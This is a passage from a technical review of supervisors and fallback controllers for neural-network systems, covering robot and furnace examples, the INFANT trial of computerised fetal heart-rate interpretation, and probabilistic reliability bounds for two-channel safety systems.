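Averaging two commands can be dangerous even when each is safe on its own. Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle. The network's command is to steer 20° left and the fallback's is to steer 20° right, and either would avoid it. With equal trust in both, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. With a trust of 0.6 in the network and 0.4 in the fallback, it steers 4° left, which probably isn't enough.

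The furnace doesn't have this second problem because its safe valve settings form an unbroken range from zero to some maximum, so the average of any two safe settings is also safe. The safe steering angles form two ranges with a gap between them. Averaging safe commands is always safe only if the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that it has no such gaps.

A blend follows neither controller's plan, so it also falls outside the fallback's safety proof, which assumes that the fallback's commands reach the plant unchanged. The supervisor can deal with both problems by running the recoverability test on the blended command and using the fallback alone if the blend fails.

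The supervisor can also change the network's command just enough to make it safe. If the highest safe setting is 40%, the supervisor reduces the network's 80% to 40%. At the obstacle, it replaces the network's chosen angle with the nearest safe one. Phan and colleagues discuss several such methods. These methods require the supervisor to know where the boundary between safe and unsafe commands lies. One of them uses an approximate boundary learned from data, so it has no formal guarantee.

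### Retraining

When the fallback takes over in the neural version of Simplex, the network keeps proposing commands in "shadow mode". These go to a simulator that calculates where each would have led one step later, and the training program rewards or penalises the network accordingly. For the rover, the reward for reaching the target was 10,000 points and the penalty for an unrecoverable command was 20,000.

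The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions and compared the results with those of ordinary training.

| Rover's network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
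| After 71,000 updates in shadow mode | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

The retraining concentrated on situations close to those in which the network had failed, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the rover may have improved less where the obstacles are arranged differently. The fallback was still needed after retraining, since the network issued an unrecoverable command in 8 runs. But safety does not depend on the retraining going well, because the fallback takes over more often if the network gets worse.

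A supervisor that corrects a network's commands during training without penalising it can leave the network dependent on those corrections. In an experiment with the pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command during training and let the network learn only from the replacements. Afterwards the network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 steps. When they instead penalised the network for its own unrecoverable commands, it issued none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

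Phan and colleagues also decided against teaching the network to imitate the fallback, because it might then perform no better than the fallback. Handelman and colleagues had taught their network to imitate their rules.

A network that estimates a quantity must be trained on correct values of that quantity. On the furnace, these could come from the thermocouple, but if it has drifted by 30 °C, the retrained network learns the same error. The network's estimates then match the thermocouple's readings, and the supervisor's comparison no longer detects the error.

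### Two supervisors on mobile robots

Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a fuzzy supervisor for a robot that moves among people. A network trained in a simulated hospital steers the robot, using a map made from laser scans. During training, it was penalised for straying too far from the commands of a classical planner, a program that chooses movements by explicit calculation. The supervisor switches to a fallback when an obstacle comes within a certain radius, which two rules determine:

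- IF the robot's speed is HIGH, THEN the radius is BIG.
- IF the robot's speed is LOW, THEN the radius is SMALL.

The fuzzy sets HIGH and LOW are centred on speeds of 1.5 m/s and 0, and BIG and SMALL on distances of 1.3 m and 0. A genetic algorithm, which tries many settings and recombines the best, tuned the widths of these sets to reduce the number of switches and critical situations, in which the robot came within 0.3 m of an obstacle. The fallback drives at only 0.5 m/s towards a point 30 cm ahead on a planned path.

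In about 40 simulated episodes for each system, the rate of critical situations was 11.4% without the supervisor and 3.5% with it. The classical planner alone had a rate of 4.8%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the test does not show that the supervised network was safer than the planner. Goldsztejn and Brafman also ran nine trials of the supervised network and nine of the classical planner on a real robot. People had to intervene 0.2 times per trial with the supervised network and 1.3 times with the planner. None of the real trials used the network without its supervisor, so they do not show how much the supervisor contributed.

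The supervised robot also oscillated more, which Goldsztejn and Brafman attribute to the switching. The rules may contribute to the switching. When the fallback slows the robot down, the radius shrinks, so an obstacle that was inside it may end up outside. If so, the network takes over again and speeds the robot up, and the radius grows.

The evidence doesn't support Goldsztejn and Brafman's claim that their system guarantees safety. They tuned the radius on simulated runs instead of deriving it from what the fallback can do, and critical situations still occurred. Their case for the fallback also relies partly on people having time to adapt to a slow robot.

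Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, tested a supervisor on a much larger machine, a wheeled robot weighing 6,000 kg. Its electric motors drive hydraulic pumps, which in turn drive the wheels, and this chain is hard to model. For each side of the robot, a network learned from a million measurements which motor speed produces a given wheel speed. The supervisor monitors the difference between the measured and the desired wheel speed, and has two limits:

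- The inner limit starts at 0.04 m/s and shrinks towards 0.02 m/s. If the error crosses it, a robust adaptive controller permanently replaces the network. This controller is less accurate but adjusts itself to disturbances.
- The outer limit starts at 0.10 m/s and shrinks towards 0.04 m/s. If the error crosses it, the machine shuts down.

The formula for the command switches between the network and the fallback by giving one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The switch works only once, so rapid switching cannot occur, but a single hard jolt makes the machine less accurate for the rest of the session. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) explains why there are two limits. A supervisor that can only shut the machine down has to do so every time the error crosses the limit, even if there is no real danger.

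In the first experiment, the network drove the robot around a circle for 200 seconds, and its error stayed within the inner limit. In the second, the adaptive controller drove the same circle with larger errors, which stayed within its wider limit when the researchers increased the motor command by 8%. The third experiment used both controllers on an S-shaped path. After 82 seconds, the researchers raised the motor command by 15%. The network's error crossed the inner limit, the adaptive controller took over, and the robot was following its target speed again about two seconds later.

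This is good evidence that the switch works on a real machine, at least for one disturbance at low speed (the left wheels were moving at about 0.15 m/s). None of the three experiments triggered a shutdown, so the outer limit's response remains untested. The supervisor also checks only whether the wheels turn at the desired speed, so the robot could follow a planned path into a trench without crossing either limit.

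## What did trials in labour wards show?

Obstetrics has produced evidence on a much larger scale than tests on real robots, which have involved a few machines and a few dozen runs at most. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Plymouth compared 17 experts with a hybrid of a neural network and an expert system. Between 2010 and 2013, a randomised trial with 47,062 women tested a descendant of that system. Both versions could only advise the doctor or midwife, who made every decision.

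Contractions restrict a baby's oxygen supply during labour, and a long shortage can damage the brain. A cardiotocograph records the baby's heart rate and the contractions as a continuous trace. Clinicians look for warning signs, such as temporary falls in the heart rate (decelerations), and decide whether to wait, test the baby's blood or deliver at once. They often recognise the signs late. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), the protocol for the later trial, cites a comparison of 38 severely asphyxiated babies with 120 others. The trace was abnormal for 87% of the asphyxiated babies and 29% of the others, and staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognise severe abnormalities. If slow recognition is the main problem, a computer that reads the trace continuously should help.

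### How the Plymouth system worked

The Plymouth group first tried to train a single network to classify the whole raw trace, but there were too many different patterns. Keith, Westgate and colleagues reported in *Suitability of artificial neural networks for feature extraction from cardiotocogram during labour* (1994) that networks became useful once numerical algorithms had prepared the data and each network had a small, well-defined task. The group trained one to assess the size of decelerations, a task clinicians find particularly difficult.

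This network agreed with two experts in 75.0% and 81.9% of cases, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (81.0%). The algorithm in a commercial monitor agreed with them in only 56.5% and 68.9% of cases, but this rose to 72.1% and 76.7% when the researchers modified it to use additional information. Most of the network's advantage therefore came from better information rather than from learning.

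An expert system with over 400 rules then combined the features of the trace with the woman's obstetric history, her risk factors and events such as an epidural. Of a supervisor's three jobs, it was doing interpretation rather than checking. Keith, Beckley and colleagues (1996) write in *Multicentre Validation of an Intelligent System for Managing Labour* that earlier computer systems had failed because they analysed only the heart rate, whereas the right response also depends on the particular labour. The Plymouth rules recommended an action and could display the reasoning behind it, so a clinician could weigh the advice as if discussing the case with an experienced colleague.

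### Fifty labours and 17 experts

Keith and colleagues tested the system against 17 experts from 16 UK centres, using 50 labours selected from a database of 2,400 high-risk ones. The outcomes ranged from healthy babies to birth asphyxia. A referee drew each paper trace from a sealed box, 15 minutes at a time, so the experts could not see what happened next or guess how long the labour would last. The experts scored each segment from 1 (no concern) to 5 (immediate delivery). They could also ask for a blood test, and the referee would supply a result. Every expert reviewed all the cases twice, at least a month apart. The system also reviewed them twice, once with an engineer entering the clinical details and once with an obstetrician.

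The system's average agreement with the experts was 67.33%. The experts' average agreement with one another ranged from 58.17% to 74.27%. Some of this would occur by chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The system's kappa was 0.31, and the experts' values ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. With observed agreement of 67.3%, the system's kappa implies a chance agreement of about 52.7%, since (0.673 − 0.527) / (1 − 0.527) ≈ 0.31.

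Keith and colleagues called the system's performance "indistinguishable" from the experts', but 14 of the 17 experts agreed with their colleagues more closely than the system did. The system did fall within the experts' range, but that range was wide, so this is a modest achievement. The system was more consistent between its two reviews than the experts were, even with an engineer who had never worked on a labour ward operating it.

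The system recommended a caesarean in 11 of the 50 labours. For those 11, an average of 31 of the 34 expert reviews also recommended one, 18 of them within 15 minutes of the system. This looks better than the overall agreement, but the measure favours reviewers who seldom recommend caesareans, because it counts only the cases in which they do. An expert who recommended 13 caesareans scored 94%, compared with 66% for one who recommended 25.

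Another 11 labours had ended in a normal delivery and a healthy baby. The system recommended no unnecessary interventions in these labours, and only two of the experts matched it. Two other experts each recommended two unnecessary caesareans. With only 11 cases, though, the system's true rate of unnecessary intervention could still be as high as one in four.

In four labours the system was slower than the experts or did not respond at all. In two of them, the baby showed signs of distress late in labour. Most experts wanted a forceps delivery, but the system only reached a score of 4, which meant "consider delivery". In the other two, the baby's heart rate fell rapidly from 160–180 beats a minute to 90–110, and the system did not classify this as severely abnormal. The clinicians at the four births did not intervene either. All four babies were born with acidosis, an excess of acid in the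 blood, and two had the metabolic kind, which indicates a longer lack of oxygen.

Keith and colleagues found that changing two rules would make the system agree with most of the experts in all four labours without affecting the others. Nobody could repair a neural network's weights so precisely. But they chose the changes using the same 50 cases that had exposed the faults, so only new cases could show whether the changes would cause mistakes elsewhere.

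The comparison also took place under unusually good conditions, because the experts had no other patients to look after and nobody had to act on the system's advice. Keith and colleagues planned a blinded study of 900 cases, followed by a large randomised trial in 1997. INFANT, the trial that eventually tested computerised interpretation, began in 2010.

### How the trial software differed

K2 Medical Systems, which grew out of the University of Plymouth, built the software for INFANT. It ran on the company's Guardian system, which displays the trace alongside the clinical notes without interpreting either. In the protocol, Brocklehurst describes the Plymouth group's tool as combining the trace with the clinical history and advising on how to manage the labour. The trial software extracted features from the trace and issued a blue, yellow or red alert, depending on how abnormal the pattern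 was.

In *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) state that the software did not recommend any action. Its alerts did not account for how long the labour had lasted, how well it was progressing, or whether the baby had passed meconium (its first stool, which can be a sign of distress).

Later accounts sometimes confuse the two versions. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021) says that the INFANT system used over 400 rules and clinical information such as risk factors and meconium. This fits the prototype but not the alerts in the trial. INFANT therefore did not test the Plymouth system's unusual ability to turn a trace into advice for a particular labour.

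### What happened to the babies

All 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland that used Guardian took part. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a group with or without the alerts, and the staff knew which group she was in. A poor outcome meant that the baby died during labour or within 28 days (excluding deaths from congenital abnormalities), had moderate or severe brain injury, or spent at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit after showing signs of harm at birth.

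| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Babies in the analysis | 23,263 | 23,351 |
| Poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) |
| Deaths | 7 | 6 |
| Moderate or severe brain injury | 18 | 21 |
| Long stay in a neonatal unit | 147 | 144 |
| Caesarean deliveries | 24.4% | 23.8% |

The adjusted risk ratio for a poor outcome was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so the result is compatible with anything from an 18% reduction in risk to a 25% increase. The trial's designers had hoped to detect a halving of the risk, which this interval rules out. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because there were only 13 and about 85% of the poor outcomes were long stays in a neonatal unit. The researchers could assess the development of 6,707 children at the age of two, and the average score was almost the same in both groups.

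The comparison measures whether switching on the alerts benefits patients, not whether rules catch a neural network's errors. To measure error-catching, researchers would have to run the same network with and without the rules and count the errors that got through in each case. Rules might catch most of a network's errors and still not help any babies, for instance if the staff already knew everything in the corrected output.

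### Why the alerts did not help

The software often misread the trace. *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes* (Steer, Kovar and colleagues, 2018) reports a panel's review of 71 babies in the trial who had done badly. The panel judged the computer's interpretation completely valid in only 24 cases. In 28 cases the panel gave it 6 or less on a scale from 0 to 10, mainly because the software had missed decelerations (15 cases), reduced variability in the heart rate (7) or contractions that came too often (5). This contradicts the view of O'Sullivan and colleagues that the software detected abnormalities effectively. The Plymouth group had trained its network for decelerations, but the review's figures do not show whether the software missed them because of the measurement or the later interpretation.

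The software also raised many false alarms. Steer examined the last red alert in 473 traces and found a valid concern about the baby in only 58%. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's. The software checked signal quality, but a clear recording of the mother's heart can pass such a check. Comparing the trace with a separate measurement of the mother's pulse would be a better test.

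Very common alerts are of limited use, even if they are accurate. In the group with alerts, 97.5% of women had at least one, 74.5% had at least one yellow alert, and 10.8% had at least one red alert. Even if every baby with a poor outcome had triggered a red alert, about 13 in 14 labours with a red alert would have ended without a poor outcome. Some of those alerts may have prompted staff to prevent harm, so they were not necessarily false.

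Another weakness was how staff responded to abnormalities they had recognised. A panel reviewing the severe cases found poor care that had probably affected the outcome in 14 of 35 babies with alerts and 13 of 36 without. Brocklehurst and colleagues wrote that most of these preventable cases seemed to involve wrong decisions after somebody had recognised the abnormality. The trial's designers had assumed that poor care results largely from failing to notice abnormal traces, but an alert adds little once staff have noticed the problem. The trial also gave staff no extra training in how to respond, and the median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups.

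Advice from the original Plymouth rules might have addressed this problem, but that is a guess. Advice based on a missed deceleration or the mother's heart rate would also have been wrong, and perhaps more persuasive than a coloured light.

The most serious objection to the trial's design is that the same staff cared for both groups. If midwives learned from the alerts to read traces better, the women without alerts would have benefited too, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk. Devoe (2025), in *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, calls the results questionable for this reason and because people may work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Keith, who had led the comparison with the 17 experts, published a letter in 2017 titled "The INFANT study-a flawed design foreseen". Frasch, Boylan and colleagues cite the letter for its concerns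 about the design in their 2017 commentary, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, which has the same title as the trial's paper.

In their full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (2018), Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues wrote that they had foreseen that staff might apply what they learned from the alerts to labours without them, but thought this unlikely to affect the results much. They expected the alerts to be especially helpful to clinicians who are poor at recognising patterns, because training does little for them. Care also differed between the two groups. Staff tested the baby's blood in 10.3% of labours with alerts and 9.5% of those without, and yellow alerts recurred about 13% less often when staff could see them. If staff had fully carried over what they learned, these differences should have disappeared.

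Because the two groups shared staff, some learning could still have hidden a small benefit, though it does not explain the computer's misreadings. Fewer babies died than the planners had expected (0.3 per 1,000 instead of about 1), which would fit an improvement in both groups, but the planners' figure was a rough estimate. Assigning whole hospitals to one group or the other would have largely avoided the problem of shared staff, but the trial would have needed even more women.

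### The limits of copying experts

Computerised interpretation may also have failed because it imitated the clinicians it was supposed to help. O'Sullivan and colleagues quote an earlier review that described such a system as a "second evaluator with similar instructions". They argue that a useful system should draw on features that people do not notice. The Plymouth experts' modest agreement with one another supports this, because a program that copies experts will also go wrong on the cases that confuse them.

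The trace itself is an imperfect guide. In a public collection of 552 recordings that O'Sullivan and colleagues discuss, three experts classed 115 traces as pathological, but only 44 of the babies had a blood pH below 7.05, a common threshold for serious acidosis. Better rules for reading the trace cannot add information it lacks. Frasch and colleagues therefore recommend recording the baby's heartbeat in finer detail and measuring the electrical activity of the brain. Devoe wants systems that combine the trace with maternal and obstetric risk factors, as the Plymouth prototype tried to do. Devoe also points out that rule-based systems can fail in situations that lack adequate rules, and that such situations are not rare.

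Two smaller trials of other rule-based systems had mixed results. According to O’Sullivan and colleagues, a trial of the Omniview-SisPorto system with 7,320 women found no significant reduction in acidosis or obstetric interventions. A trial with 720 women used different measurements, including tiny fluctuations in the heart rate, and reported lower risks for every outcome, but O’Sullivan and colleagues consider it too small to be conclusive.

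Another approach is to train a network on what happened to the babies instead of experts' judgements. One such network learned from more than 35,000 births. On past records, it identified 50% of the babies who had serious problems and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Clinicians at the time intervened for 31% of the babies with problems and 15% of the others. This result is promising, but the Plymouth system also did well on past records, and the network could face the same difficulties on a busy ward.

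### Sharp and fuzzy rules for umbilical blood

The Plymouth researchers also built an expert system for use just after birth. It had no neural network to supervise, but they made both sharp and fuzzy versions of its rules, which allows a rare direct comparison. Garibaldi and Ifeachor explain in *The Development of a Fuzzy Expert System* that blood from the umbilical cord can reveal whether a baby was short of oxygen during labour. An analyser measures the acidity and gases in one sample from an artery and one from the vein. Staff often take both samples from the same vessel or let air into the syringe, and in one trial a quarter of the attempts failed to give a complete pair of results.

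The sharp rules first checked the data. For example, acidity and carbon dioxide are closely related in blood, so the system rejected combinations well outside the range in its database of over 2,000 samples. It then checked that the two samples differed enough to have come from different vessels, and assigned the result to one of 54 categories, from normal to severe metabolic acidaemia (too much acid in the blood after a long lack of oxygen). These checks on a laboratory instrument are much like those a supervisor makes on a neural network.

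Before releasing the system, the developers simulated equipment faults and tested it on almost 1,000 artificial samples at the middle and edges of the rules' ranges. In six cases the result differed from their prediction, and each time the experts preferred the system's answer. More than 25 UK hospitals installed it. Garibaldi and Ifeachor credit this quick acceptance partly to the decision not to have the system recommend treatment, which made validation easier. INFANT suggests that withholding recommendations also has a drawback, because clinicians must work out the right response alone.

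The developers then converted 21 of the sharp rules into fuzzy ones because they expected gradual boundaries to reflect clinical judgement better. They used the old thresholds as the midpoints between categories. To test the change, six clinicians ranked 50 difficult cases by how likely the baby was to have suffered harm. The table compares each version's ranking with the clinicians' and with the Apgar score, a 0-to-10 rating of a baby's condition shortly after birth. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

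| Version | Clinicians, 50 cases | Apgar score, 50 cases | Apgar score, 383 abnormal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rules | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzy rules, directly converted | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Fuzzy rules, after tuning | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Making the boundaries gradual initially made the system worse. The fuzzy version outperformed the sharp one only after an optimisation program adjusted it to match the clinicians' rankings. The 0.93 measures agreement with those same rankings, so it is not an independent result. The improvement on the 383 abnormal cases is better evidence, but nobody tuned the sharp rules in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fuzzy logic and how much from tuning.

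For a later version, the developers interviewed the experts again, wrote new fuzzy rules and represented each measurement as a range instead of an exact number. Without further tuning, the new version's rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with those of three experts who had taken part in the earlier comparison. The correlation with a fourth expert was 0.61, but that expert also disagreed with the other three. When the experts had to describe each case in words such as "severe" or "mild", they agreed relatively poorly with one another and with the system.

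## How much safer does the supervisor make the system?

The labour-ward trial could measure results directly because it followed tens of thousands of births. Designers of a furnace or an aircraft want to know how safe the system will be before it goes into service, so they try to calculate it. Suppose the steel furnace's network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to respond), and the supervisor misses 1 dangerous output in 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a dangerous output gets through once in 100,000 demands. These figures, like all the furnace figures below, are invented.

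The multiplication is valid only if the network and the supervisor fail independently. If the supervisor misses 30% of the dangerous outputs that actually occur, a dangerous output gets through in 3 of every 10,000 demands, thirty times as often as if the failures were independent.

### Difficult demands

A supervisor that misses 1% of errors in tests can easily miss 30% in service. Suppose a network estimates a furnace's temperature from camera images, and the supervisor compares each estimate with the reading of a pyrometer, an instrument that measures temperature from the light a hot object gives off. Smoke fills the furnace in 1% of the images and obscures the view of both the camera and the pyrometer. Engineers test the supervisor by inserting wrong estimates at random moments. It misses 1% of them overall, but 30% in smoke and about 0.7% in clear air. The network gives dangerous outputs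 only in smoke, in a tenth of the smoky images. The probability that an image produces a dangerous output and the supervisor misses it is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote the general formula from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = a × b + Cov(α, β).

Here *a* and *b* are the overall failure probabilities of the two components, and α and β are their failure probabilities on each kind of demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both components. In the smoke example, *a* × *b* is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00029, so almost all the risk comes from the covariance, which simple multiplication leaves out.

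Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 versions of an ordinary program written independently from the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of using multiple versions, and former students of his objected that independence can hold if the developers follow best practice. Littlewood and Rushby side with the experimental evidence. They add that a second version can still help a great deal, but nobody can say in advance how much.

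The same caution applies to several neural networks working in parallel. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén recommend such groups for aircraft and suggest training the networks on different data or giving them different architectures. That should reduce shared errors, but when smoke blocks the camera's view of the melt, it still affects every network that uses the camera.

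### Measuring the right probability

A designer needs the probability that the supervisor catches a dangerous output, given that the network has produced one. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) uses this conditional probability in a bound on the whole system. Let *f* be the probability of a dangerous failure under the intended conditions, *d* the probability of detecting such a failure, and *s* the probability that the system is operating outside those conditions. Then

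P(unsafe) ≤ f(1 − s − d) + s.

With *f* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.7, the bound is 3 in 10,000 if the furnace always runs under the intended conditions. If it runs outside them on 1 demand in 1,000, the bound rises to about 13 in 10,000, because the formula counts every such demand as an undetected failure.

Measuring *d* takes a lot of testing, because only dangerous outputs count. In 10,000 tests the furnace network produces about ten. If the supervisor catches all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 would require it to catch about 300 dangerous outputs without a miss. That would take about 300,000 tests, each with a probe reading. A better network makes this harder, since it produces fewer dangerous outputs to test the supervisor on.

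The result also depends on how often each condition occurs. If a new grade of scrap tripled the number of smoky images, the system's failure probability would triple too, even though neither component had changed. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises existing monitoring methods because they typically report whether a constraint has been violated, not how probable a failure is, and usually ignore how common each context is. The system may also be unsure which context it is in.

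### What programmers' checks caught

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, studied how well people write checks on a program. Each of 24 programmers first wrote checks using only the requirements for an aerospace application, then added checks to a program that someone else had written to those requirements.

The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks could have caught an error but were in the wrong place in the program, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the requirements were less effective alone than when combined with checks based on the code.

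Even so, the checks revealed faults that a vote among 28 versions of the program had missed on a million random inputs. The researchers attributed this to the fact that the checks could examine intermediate results, whereas a vote compares only final answers.

This is evidence that written checks can add something that more copies of the same function do not. It is less encouraging for supervisors of neural networks, because the programmers could read the code and place a check where an intermediate result had a known meaning. A network's intermediate values rarely have a known meaning, so its supervisor has to rely mostly on checks of the input and output, much as the programmers did when they had only the requirements. The programmers also varied so much that a good result with one team's rules is weak evidence about another team's.

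### A supervisor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their method grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

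Let *A* be the complex channel and *B* the simple one, where a channel is a component that can bring the system to a safe state by itself. The analysis uses two numbers:

- p_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
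2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. For a known p_A, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probability in step 4 is therefore p_A × p_B.

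Hence P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The bound needs no assumption about difficult demands because whether the supervisor is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Smoke, for example, can make a supervisor more likely to fail at that moment without changing the chance that it was badly designed. Step 3 also allows for the worst possible overlap between the failures.

To give p_B a meaning, Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating B as a random draw from all the programs its development process might have produced. Imagine 100 furnaces whose supervisors come from 100 separate projects. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, about 99 of the supervisors are perfect and their furnaces never suffer this kind of failure. The remaining supervisor may be useless, in which case its furnace fails once in 1,000 demands. The average across all the furnaces is then 1 in 100,000, the same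 as in the tempting calculation, but an owner does not know which kind of supervisor their furnace has.

A known miss rate cannot be used as p_B. If tests show that a supervisor misses 1 dangerous output in 100, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A. The calculation therefore shows no benefit from the learned monitors for runways and road users described earlier, all of which missed errors in testing. It is better suited to a simple supervisor, such as a few lines of code that cut the fuel when a thermocouple reads above a limit. A proof that the code meets its specification would help lower p_B, but the specification may be wrong. Engineers also have to add hardware failures, such as a drifting thermocouple, because the calculation leaves them out.

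Under the all-or-nothing definition of perfection, even a supervisor that would fail once in a billion years is imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax this definition in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* by allowing a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that the channel is in practice equivalent to a perfect one.

### Doubts about the two numbers

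Nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly support values of p_A down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the tests follow the same distribution as real demands and that someone can reliably judge each result. They suggest that values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such a probability. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* tries to base the assessment on the operating record of similar earlier systems. If B fails in testing, it is not perfect and has to be replaced.

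An assessor's doubts about the two numbers can also be connected. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Suppose the developers are equally likely to be good, with p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, or mediocre, with both numbers three times as high. Multiplying the two numbers within each case and then averaging gives the correct result, 5 in 100,000. Multiplying their averages, 0.002 and 0.02, gives only 4 in 100,000.

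Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a connection is the possibility of a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats both channels. They therefore set aside a probability *C* for it and assume that the system then fails every time:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B now stand for the assessor's average estimates when there is no common fault. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from *C*. If better engineering reduced p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures, so this floor is hard to get below.

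On the furnace, a common cause might be a power failure that stops both the camera and the thermocouple, or a wrong temperature limit that the network's trainers and the supervisor's programmers took from the same document. It might also be a shared computer. Forsberg and colleagues point out that putting several functions on one chip can make common faults harder to analyse, although the chip's different kinds of processor may help to reveal design errors.

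Littlewood and Povyakalo use a different method, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This holds however the two doubts are related. But the remaining 15% covers cases where the failure probability might be far higher, so 10⁻⁸ is not the assessor's overall probability of failure.

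### Retraining changes what the supervisor catches

Suppose the furnace network produces 10 dangerous outputs in 10,000 demands and the supervisor misses 30% of them, so 3 get through. Retraining cuts the dangerous outputs to 2, but the supervisor misses 80% of those, so 1.6 get through. The system is less than twice as safe as before, whereas it would be five times safer if the supervisor still missed only 30%. The retraining removed nearly all the errors that the supervisor would have caught anyway (from 7 down to 0.4) but only about half of those it would have missed.

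In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network. A monitor without machine learning used LiDAR, a laser scanner, to track objects ahead. If the car came too close to an obstacle to stop with a normal response, the monitor applied the brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per version.

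They first ran every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same run and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The replay ensured that the monitor faced exactly the accident the network had caused. The table compares the network after the second and fifth stages of training.

| Traffic | Stage 2 alone, crashes per km | Crashes prevented | Stage 2 with monitor | Stage 5 alone, crashes per km | Crashes prevented | Stage 5 with monitor |
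|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the later network was safer than the earlier one without the monitor but more dangerous with it. In the worst case, with twice as many vehicles, the later network crashed 26% less often than the earlier one without the monitor and 18% more often with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's effect on the earlier network and assumed it would prevent the same share of the later network's crashes would have underestimated the accident rate by 39%.

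Here the system got worse, whereas in the furnace example it still improved. Removing errors that the monitor catches cannot by itself make the system worse, so the later network must also have caused more crashes that the monitor could not prevent.

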